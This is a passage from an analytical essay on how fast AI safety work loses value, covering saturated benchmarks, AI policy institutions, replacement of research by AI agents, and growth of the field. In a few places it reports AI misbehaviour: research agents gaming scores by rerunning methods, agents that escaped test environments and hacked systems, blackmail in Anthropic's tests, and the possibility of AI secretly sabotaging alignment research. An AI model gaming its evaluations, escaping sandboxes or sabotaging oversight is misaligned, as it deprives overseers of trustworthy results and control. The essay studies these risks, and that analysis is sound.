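The software for running tests has lasted longer than the questions. AISI released its testing platform, Inspect, in April 2024. Epoch AI still ran FrontierMath on it in January 2026, and AISI was still adding to it that June. Such a platform needs upkeep but doesn't become useless when a model gets full marks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in about ten weeks the group upgraded Inspect twice, gave models ten times as many tokens, corrected two Tier 4 problems and reran several models.

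An evaluation's format can also stay useful after AI systems have solved its problems. First Proof (2026) tests AI on a new batch of ten research problems each round and has experts grade the answers. In October 2026, the best system solved nine problems in the third batch, and at least one other system solved the tenth. The organisers had already planned another batch for January. They can keep their grading methods and make the next problems harder, and new problems are less likely to have leaked.

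Epoch AI went further and replaced its questions with ones that nobody had answered. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two. Software checks the proofs, so the test needs no answer key. Solutions will eventually enter training data, but Epoch AI can exclude any problem solved before a model's training cutoff. Each exclusion leaves fewer problems for comparing later models, so the questions still run out, but more slowly and visibly.

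In 2023, the Center for AI Safety argued that work on benchmarks is robust to changes of architecture. This is largely true of the ability to run a test, since many tests use only a system's behaviour. But Tier 4 and Zero Energy expired because models became good enough to pass them, not because of a new architecture. Robustness to architecture therefore supports a low depreciation rate for testing software and methods, but not for the questions.

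### When a full score is a success

A test of a dangerous capability has served its purpose once a model passes it and somebody acts on the result. AISI said that Zero Energy supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk category. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI had published its rating two weeks before AISI published its results, so AISI's public warning mostly confirmed what the company had already said.

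An estimate should include the full value of such a warning when it arrives, even if the test has no further use. The test does lose its ability to reassure. Before any model passed Zero Energy, a failure was some evidence that a model could not break into a well-defended network. It was weaker evidence than a pass, because a model may fail for lack of time or a good prompt. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. Once the best models pass, only a harder test can show where their limits are.

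A full score on a test of conduct is good news only if the model also behaves well outside the test. Akhtar and colleagues likewise treat saturation of benchmarks in general as progress when it reflects real mastery of a task. Anthropic's blackmail tests showed that a model can score nearly perfectly and still misbehave in less familiar situations.

### The cost of a year of valid measurement

Suppose a test costs $2 million to build. Each year of valid measurements costs $2 million if the test stays valid for one year, but only $500,000 if it stays valid for four. If the project's benefit is proportional to how long the test stays valid, the longer life makes each dollar four times as effective.

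Reusing the durable parts recovers some of the difference. The table compares four ways to get four years of measurement. Its costs are invented and exclude upkeep and running the tests.

| Design | Total cost over four years | Cost per valid year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test that lasts four years | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| A completely new test every year | $8 million | $2 million |
| $1.2 million of reusable software and methods, plus $0.8 million of new questions every year | $4.4 million | $1.1 million |
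| The same, but each year's questions cost 50% more than the last | $7.7 million | $1.9 million |

The last row may be realistic for some cyber tests. A testing company told Axios that it had been considering a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on unpublished software vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability could cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would use up half to all of a $2 million budget.

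Construction time makes short-lived tests even more expensive per year of use. If the one-year and four-year lifetimes start when designers choose the difficulty, and building takes five months as it did for Zero Energy, the tests provide 7 and 43 months of valid measurement. The short-lived test then costs about $3.4 million per year and the other about $560,000, a sixfold difference instead of fourfold. But if the critical period is only a year away, both tests provide the same seven useful months, and paying extra for the longer life would gain nothing.

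## How long institutions, rules and influence last

Institutions and rules usually lose most of their value all at once. A regulator can be fully effective for years until an election brings in a government that cuts its powers, or until a legislature stops funding it. A safety agreement with an AI developer may last until another company buys the developer and drops the agreement. A yearly chance of reversal therefore describes this loss better than steady decay does.

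As with fixes that fail all at once, a constant rate δ leaves a share e^(−δt) standing after t years. Adding this up over all future years gives the expected life:

∫ e^(−δt) dt = 1/δ

At δ = 0.1, an institution lasts ten years on average. Half are gone within seven years, but the 37% that last longer than ten raise the average.

When an institution can end suddenly rather than decay gradually, its good condition today is weak evidence that it will exist next year. But a repeal is easy to see, so a funder can stop paying for work that depended on the rule. One election can also end many rules at once.

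A constant rate also does not reflect the political calendar. Suppose a US federal rule has a 40% chance (an invented figure) of being revoked each time a presidential term begins, and no chance in between. The average rate is 0.13 a year, which implies a 68% chance of lasting three years. But a rule issued just after an inauguration would be certain to last three years, while one issued a year before an inauguration would have only a 60% chance of lasting two. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so for someone who expects the critical period in 2027, the danger to a federal rule is that the current president changes course rather than that an election brings in a new one.

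### How long policies last in general

The best evidence on policy persistence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff's dissertation research, summarised in Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*. Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Luck largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and later differences between them show the effect of passing a policy.

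A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed were also in force, mostly because supporters tried again and won. Passing a policy therefore raised its chance of being in force 100 years later by about 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff notes that cost-effectiveness estimates typically count only about five years of effect from a policy campaign.

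The 40-point gap reflects both reversal and replacement. Reversal alone was rare, since losing 20% in a century is an average rate of 0.002 a year. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the whole gap at about 50 years. A constant rate with that half-life would leave 25 points after a century instead of 40, so the loss must slow down as policies age. The explanation that best fits the data is that people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies likely to attract more public interest afterwards were less likely to last.

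That is a reason for caution about AI, where public attention is growing. The sample also contains few policies on any one subject, and it records whether a policy was in force, not whether it still worked. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed similar persistence, although bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. The referendum results are reasonable evidence about how seldom legislatures repeal statutes, but poor evidence about executive orders, agency mandates and company agreements, which make up much of AI policy so far.

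Presidents can revoke executive orders on their own, but they seldom do. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017), Pfiffner and Lee counted 4,244 orders from Truman to Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508 of them, or 12%. Presidents who succeeded someone from the other party reversed 7.8 orders a year, only slightly more than the 7.1 reversed by those who succeeded someone from their own party. The count seems to omit a 1986 order in which Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, since it lists no more than 52 reversals by any president except George W. Bush. Including those would raise the share to about a fifth, but most of them had already served their purpose.

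Most executive orders are routine, and the few that set contested policy are reversed much sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes an April 1992 order that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Three reversals in just under 17 years is a rate of 0.18 a year, close to Cook's guess for influence. The example is extreme, but AI policy may be more like it than like a routine order.

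The political scientist Foster argues that how long a policy lasts depends more on the strength of its supporters than on its legal form. Strong groups can get legislation passed and defend it later, while weak groups settle for executive action, which they later lose. On this view, statutes would outlast executive orders even if they were no harder to repeal. A policy can also strengthen its own supporters. Under Obama, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that were legal under state law. The next administration formally withdrew that guidance in January 2018, but the industry had grown by then, and two years later there was no clear sign that enforcement had resumed.

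### The AI record since 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, within days of returning to office. The main loss was the requirement that developers share AI test results with the government. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) notes that the order had imposed this requirement using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. Most of the order told agencies to build up their own expertise, and their staff kept what they had already learned. But Trump also ordered a review of every policy and action taken under the old order, which put many smaller measures at risk at once.

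The US AI Safety Institute survived that review. The Commerce Department had announced it on 1 November 2023 as part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release, and later that year it published results from testing one model from each company.

In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). The institute's stated mission in 2024 had been to identify and mitigate AI safety risks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a newer remit, which covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for national security risks. The emphasis is on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center is also meant to guard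 American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Government testing therefore continued, but with a narrower purpose and a new duty to promote the industry.

The centre was short of money throughout. The 2026 budget agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "up to" $10 million for the centre and "no less than" $55 million for NIST's wider AI research. The think tank IFP also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the centre's total to about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks and $26 million for a minimal version of them. The administration requested $27 million for 2027.

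The centre then lost much of its public role within a single presidential term. In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director became acting head. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. Senator Budd's office raised the matter in a letter to two White House officials that month (2026).

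By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) that the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

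The centre still publishes some research, although the same story says it has stopped. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and recent guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The centre is also taking comments until February 2027 on NIST's draft advice about measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. The public no longer gets regular reports on the leading American models, which matter most for catastrophic risk, but the centre still produces methods others can use.

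An institute can be renamed without declining. In early 2025 the British government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on national security and crime. The institute later built and published some of the hardest cyber tests described in the previous section.

Congress may yet make the US centre harder to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, tried to do the same in 2024. If Foster is right, the centre's supporters will matter more to its survival than the statute. Those supporters now include OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

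Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models*, The Next Web, August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. These powers have not yet been tested in a long dispute.

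On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such access could be very valuable, but it depends on the companies' continued consent.

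### Surviving on paper and surviving in effect

A cost-effectiveness estimate should count the effect of an institution or rule rather than rely on its legal status, which can be misleading. The American centre has existed continuously since 2023 but has lost some of its usefulness, while the cannabis guidance kept its effect after the government withdrew it.

Technical thresholds are a common reason for a law that is still in force to lose its effect. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing, so increasingly capable models could fall below any fixed threshold. Brookings reports that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and that in December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the later GPT-4o with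 a model whose final training run cost $5.6 million. The two figures do not include quite the same costs, but a rule limited to training runs above $50 million would have covered GPT-4 and not DeepSeek's model.

The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation, which should help the Act stay relevant. Gaps in a law's scope are harder to fix. The EU's planned investigations concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, but some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research, according to The Next Web's October report, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. If they are right, the Act could remain in force without covering one of the most dangerous things developers do.

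An estimate can include both kinds of loss by adding their rates. Suppose a statute has a reversal rate of 0.02 a year and its technical content goes out of date at 0.3 a year. After five years there is a 90% chance that the statute still stands, but its expected value is only 20% of the original. Halving the risk of repeal would raise that to 21%. Letting the regulator update the rules, so that the content ages at 0.1 instead of 0.3, would raise it to 55%. (All these rates are invented.)

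Updating tests takes staff and money. IFP's budget assumes that once the US centre has built its tests, they "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free engineers for other work. AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that this is optimistic. If tests keep going out of date that quickly, a testing body on a fixed budget will become less useful every year, even without political interference.

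### Does a 25% rate fit?

Cook's 2022 guess that influence depreciates at a rate of 0.25 a year implies an expected life of four years. The table compares this guess with the AI record up to 5 December 2026. A "formal end" means a rule or body ceased to exist, and a "major cut" means any large loss of function, including a formal end.

| Rule, body or arrangement | Years observed | Formal ends | Major cuts |
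| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order of 2023 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| US institute, under all its names | 3.1 | 0 | 2 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's access at Anthropic | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four evaluators' access at OpenAI | Under 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.8 | 1 | 3 |

One formal end in 4.8 years gives a rate of 0.21 a year, very close to Cook's guess. Counting three major cuts gives a rate of 0.62, or an expected life of 19 months. The count of three depends on judgement, because it includes the institute's narrower remit in 2025 and the pause in its public reports in 2026. Someone who saw the new remit as a sensible change of focus would count two cuts, for a rate of 0.41.

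The agreement between 0.21 and 0.25 means very little. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 1.15, so the record is compatible with an expected life anywhere from ten months to 200 years. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent, but the same administration caused all three losses. The selection is uneven because it leaves out state laws and company policies, and the European and company arrangements are too new to have been tested much.

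The record makes it hard to defend one depreciation rate for every kind of influence. I would roughly estimate the rate for a statute at 0.01 to 0.05 a year for repeal, plus 0.1 to 0.4 for outdated content. For executive orders and agency mandates, 0.2 to 0.6 seems reasonable. Voluntary access and personal contacts might fall between 0.25 and 1, because a change of management can end them suddenly. At these rates, after five years a statute would keep 11% to 58% of its value, an order or mandate 5% to 37%, and voluntary access at most 29%.

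## Work that others or AI systems would have done later

The rates so far describe how work loses its usefulness. Replacement, the loss that occurs when someone else would have produced the same work later, needs a rate of its own. Let κ be the yearly rate at which someone else would have produced the work, if nobody had done so already. The chance that nobody else would have produced it by year t is e^(−κt). If the work also depreciates at rate δ, the share of its original value that a funder can still count is

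e^(−δt) × e^(−κt) = e^(−(δ+κ)t)

Suppose a charity pays for a monitoring method, with invented rates of δ = 0.25 and κ = 0.5, so others would have taken two years on average to build it. After two years the method keeps 61% of its usefulness, and there is a 37% chance that the world would still have lacked it. The charity can count the product of the two, or 22% of the method's original usefulness. If the date of the critical period is uncertain, with a mean wait of five years, κ is added to δ in the denominator, and the expected decay factor falls from 0.44 to 0.21.

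Replacement also reduces the benefit of making work more durable. For a risk that continues every year, the total reduction becomes r/(δ + κ). Lowering δ from 0.25 to 0.05 multiplies that total by five without replacement (κ = 0), but increases it by only 36% when κ = 0.5.

The formula assumes that the two losses are independent. If the most durable methods are also the ones that other people most want to build, the true share is lower. The formula also counts no benefit from the funder's work after the replacement date, although the other team can then work on something else. That saving is large if the other team is made up of scarce experts, and small if AI systems would have done the work for a few hundred dollars.

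### The argument from cheap AI labour

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. A project that one team drops may therefore wait years for another team to take it up. AI systems that do research could shorten this wait, because a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. If these systems can soon do whatever humans leave undone today, κ rises for a large part of the field at once.

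In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, DiGiovanni objects to applying this discount selectively. Some people think humans needn't research s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) now, because aligned AI systems can do it if alignment succeeds, and there is little hope of shaping the future if alignment fails. DiGiovanni points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to delegate alignment work to AI systems, arguably including the hardest parts, so anyone who discounts s-risk research for this reason must discount alignment research too. One commenter replied that they already discounted alignment research in this way.

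κ can differ between alignment and s-risk research without inconsistency, because people need some alignment results before they can trust AI systems with any research, whereas much s-risk research might be able to wait. DiGiovanni accepts that alignment work probably makes more counterfactual difference, but thinks people overstate the gap, since an AI's tendency towards destructive conflict may also depend on early choices.

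The case for a large discount on alignment work depends on two claims that DiGiovanni calls plausible. The first is that companies would anyway align models on tasks that humans can check, because this makes the models useful. The second is that models that only predict and don't act as agents could help with the harder tasks at little risk. The second claim fits current practice poorly, because the AI systems that do research in recent studies are agents that plan and run their own experiments.

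### Where AI researchers already beat people

Wen and colleagues gave such agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

Chen and colleagues ran the larger August 2026 test on the ten faults described earlier. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models for up to 48 hours. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers hid another benchmark from them to check that the gains were real. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research each spent up to eight hours devising methods, and produced 30 ideas for seven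 of the faults.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 that didn't.

The comparison favours the agents, since the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But this matters less for judging whether agents could replace researchers than for comparing their skill. A company doesn't need agents that are better than people at each attempt if it can buy an entire search for less than one person's idea. Five agents working for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model usage, cost about $960, excluding graphics processors. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single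 idea.

A smaller experiment came closer to real safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, so Sonnet 5 did not replace all of Anthropic's work. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements their agents found survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

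The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheats became a reported result, though the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

AI can therefore supply a fix within hours when a fault has good benchmarks. The limit on κ is now whether somebody builds the benchmarks, pays for the search and uses the result.

### Where their judgement is weaker

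There is no such score for choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the two proposals' scores were far apart. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every model's results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

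Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the results are weak evidence of which model judges best.

The human standard isn't very reliable, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, and a preference they share can still be wrong. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which makes the gap look easier to close.

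Models do much better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight tasks typical of frontier AI development, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. By this measure of efficiency, models' ability has doubled every three months since December 2025. But their final scores haven't accelerated in the same way and double about every 15 months, so a forecast of κ shouldn't rely on the faster figure.

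Other fields show a similar split. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models produce better political science study designs than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI research proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test is less direct, since an unpublished idea could still be good.

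### Which work is replaceable soon

The evidence suggests that κ is high for work with a clear score and lower for deciding what to score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar distinction between tasks that agents can take over, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and work that people still do, which includes choosing the metrics, describing the threats and judging whether a technique will work on smarter models.

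*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores five areas of safety research out of ten for how readily AI could speed them up. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities score 5.9, control of untrusted AI 5.8, interpretability 5.5, methods for supervising AI 4.8 and alignment theory 4.0. The scores average the writer's judgement with those of several AI models. Alignment theory gets most of its points for needing little computing power. Without that factor, it would score 1.6 and evaluations would score 5.2.

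Some later AI work will only appear to replace earlier safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that research done by AI could lead to confident but false conclusions about safety even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. People can check a proof or a program, but they are much worse at judging whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in dangerous situations, or how far a set of studies share the same mistake. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same errors, so a human study could remain useful as an independent check even after AI has reproduced it.

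Nobody has measured κ, so the values below are judgements that fit this evidence. The shares combine these values with the depreciation rates given earlier for each type of result.

| Type of work | Range for κ | Share left after two years, depreciation only | Share left after two years, with replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe against a fault with good benchmarks | 1 to 3 | 6% to 41% | Under 1% to 6% |
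| Interpretability or monitoring method | 0.3 to 1 | 25% to 61% | 3% to 33% |
| Finding about how training generalises | 0.2 to 0.7 | 45% to 82% | 11% to 55% |
| General concept, proof or experimental design | 0.1 to 0.5 | 82% to 96% | 30% to 79% |

For general concepts, the range for κ lies at or above the top of the range for δ. An analyst who correctly gives them a low depreciation rate but ignores κ could therefore miss most of the loss. Proofs probably have a κ near the top of its range, because AI is already strong in mathematics and software can check the answers. Work that depends on trust between people may have a much lower κ. DiGiovanni's example is reducing racing between AI companies, which seems hard to delegate to an AI.

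Even in the first row, people aren't entirely replaceable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

### Does automation make present research pointless?

People can use unfinished research to guide AI systems doing research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, argues that this makes even theory that humans could not make practical for decades valuable. People can direct these systems towards a line of work only as well as they understand it themselves, and otherwise have to rely on the AI's own choice of direction. The poor TASTE scores support this argument.

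The August study gives it mixed support. Human starting ideas made no difference, but every run had access to published research, and the agents relied on it heavily. Nearly all (98%) of their methods against sycophancy followed an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the score on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran each version only once. One more idea may add little where the literature is rich and a benchmark can separate good methods from bad, but alignment theory has neither a rich literature nor such a benchmark.

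One commenter objected to the 2025 post, guessing that short timelines still cut the usefulness of long-term research about tenfold and warning that a mistaken theory could entrench bad ideas. If replacement two years from now accounted for all of that reduction, κ would be 1.15, more than twice the top of the table's range for concepts. Another commenter said the work is wasted unless someone directs AI researchers to continue it, so credibility with the companies' leaders matters. A third disagreed, saying that outsiders can use public models for their own research. Outsiders can do this only while companies keep selling access to their best models and they can afford enough computing power.

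Automation also depends on earlier safety work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists what could prevent it: people may be unable to evaluate the research, the AI may secretly sabotage it, or there may be too little data, time or money. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Human research that supplies those examples, or finds ways to detect sabotage, becomes more valuable when automation is close. Carlsmith also expects automated experimental research to help automate conceptual work by testing ways to evaluate conceptual work. If so, κ for conceptual work could stay low for several years and then rise suddenly, which a constant rate cannot represent.

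Timing sets the firmest limit on the discount, because AI cannot replace human work on a result that people need before AI can produce it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that the critical period comes before AI can reproduce some result, and that once AI can reproduce it, doing so takes a day. The decay factor for replacement is then 0.4, however cheap AI labour becomes. The forecast that rates the five safety areas predicts that AI will speed up most capability research tenfold before it speeds up safety research as much, which would make it more likely that the critical period comes first.

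The clearest case is research on whether the first AI agents that do research can be trusted. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The plan works only if the first generation isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, and people have to establish that without relying on what the agents say about themselves.

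## Whether talent and concepts offset expiring fixes

Some assets in AI safety can gain value over time. A researcher can train other researchers, and a good concept can make later work easier. If a funder splits money between assets like these and fixes that soon expire, growth in the assets could make up for the losses on the fixes, depending on how fast the assets actually grow.

### How much of the spending has to grow

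An asset's net growth, g, is the yearly rate at which it gains usefulness through teaching, recruitment and cheaper later work, minus the rate at which it loses usefulness because people leave and skills or ideas go out of date. Suppose a share a of the spending's initial value is in growing assets and the rest is in fixes that decay at rate δ. After T years, the whole is worth

a × e^(gT) + (1 − a) × e^(−δT)

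times its initial value. Setting this equal to 1 gives the share that exactly offsets the decay:

a = (1 − e^(−δT)) ÷ (e^(gT) − e^(−δT))

This example assumes net growth of 10% a year and a one-year half-life for fixes, both invented figures. After five years, the growing assets are worth 1.65 times their initial value and the fixes 3% of theirs, so the growing assets must make up about 60% of the initial total for that total to hold its value. After two years, the growing assets are worth 1.22 times their initial value and the fixes 25%, so the required share is about 77%. The table gives the required share for other growth rates, with the same half-life for fixes.

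| Net growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 91% | 88% | 77% | 61% |
| 10% | 83% | 77% | 60% | 37% |
| 25% | 64% | 54% | 28% | 8% |
| 40% | 50% | 38% | 13% | 2% |

These are shares of initial value, which match shares of money only if a dollar buys the same initial value in both parts. If net growth is negative, no share is large enough.

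If the critical period is near, talent and concepts have little time to grow, but fixes also have less time to expire. With 10% annual growth in talent and concepts, a portfolio split evenly between them and fixes keeps 80% of its value after one year and 74% after two. It bottoms out at 73% after about two and a half years and returns to its starting value after almost seven years. Training delays make short waits worse. If new people take a year to add anything beyond their initial value, the share of talent and concepts needed to offset expiring fixes over two years rises from 77% to 88%.

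An uncertain date raises the expected value of the growing assets, because the wait could be very long. With a mean wait of five years, the required share falls from 60% to 44%. With a mean wait of ten years, the growing assets would have infinite expected value, which shows only that it is unreasonable to assume 10% growth forever.

### How fast the field is growing

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did in 2025. It puts the growth at 3,000% over eight years, or about 54% a year.

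The count depends heavily on who qualifies. The same article credits BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, with reaching over 7,000 people, and says that almost 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. Either BlueDot has taught a very large part of the field, or the two figures are based on different definitions. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

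Publications have grown even faster than headcount. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of papers accepted at the conferences it covers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number slightly more than doubled each year on average. Most of this research relies on benchmarks and model internals, and little of it uses evidence from deployed systems or audits. Much of the new work may therefore be the kind that loses value quickly.

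More researchers also don't produce proportionally more research. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), a study of computer science publishing, finds that the average AI researcher now appears on 69.5% more papers a year, but the average team has grown by 87.2%. If each paper is divided equally among its authors, output per person has fallen by 9.5%. This figure doesn't measure how useful the papers are, and large teams may do better work, but it is a reason to expect useful work to grow more slowly than headcount.

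### Who stays and who leaves

The best retention figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who answered, 78% were working on alignment, in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share working on alignment could be as low as 36%, if none of those who didn't answer were doing so, or as high as 90%, if they all were.

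MATS, which trained 446 fellows over four years, has since reported that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If the other 20% left at a steady rate over an average of two years (a guess), attrition would be 0.11 a year.

Much of the loss may happen at the start, though. MATS followed up with fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024 and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety work. People who never enter the field make a programme less productive, but they don't shrink the number of researchers year after year. Attrition among those who do enter could therefore be well below 0.11.

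A later survey is less useful. MATS (2026) analyses a 2025 survey of alumni and warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. It also gives inconsistent figures for the share working at AI safety organisations, with 83% to 100% of each cohort in its table but 50% to 80% or more in its summary.

Moves into capabilities work are probably more common than the 2024 survey suggests. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, called MATS's alumni "our alumni" and said that eight work in safety for every one in capabilities, compared with 56 to one in the survey. At eight to one, training people would do more harm than good only if a capabilities researcher did over eight times as much harm as a safety researcher did good. The commenter thinks the harm is far smaller, and that one new safety researcher may offset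 about a hundred new capabilities researchers.

Another commenter was much more pessimistic. Earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and anyone who counts this may conclude that those efforts did more harm than good. The post replies that anyone who counts the companies should also credit the efforts with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risks. It adds that AI now attracts so much money and interest that recruiting more people to work on safety can hardly speed it up. The second point is convincing for money spent today, even for someone who thinks the early efforts backfired.

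### Growth that a grant actually causes

The field's growth of 54% a year can't be used directly as g in the formula, because g should include only the growth caused by the funder's own spending. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest that followed large language models, and the people who joined because of that surge would have come without the funder's spending.

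Coefficient Giving has tried to measure the effect of fieldbuilding, which is work to recruit, train and support people. In 2023 it asked 329 people who were doing relevant work, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% listed a programme or organisation funded by its capacity-building team as one of their top four influences. University groups ranked highest, at 25%. But Coefficient Giving was evaluating its own grants, and someone who remembers a student group as decisive might have entered the field a year later without it.

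Spending on people compounds only if the people it trains bring in others. Suppose attrition is 0.11 a year and skills go out of date at an invented rate of 0.10 a year. Each person would then have to add 0.31 equally good researchers a year, or about one every three years, for net growth to reach 10% a year.

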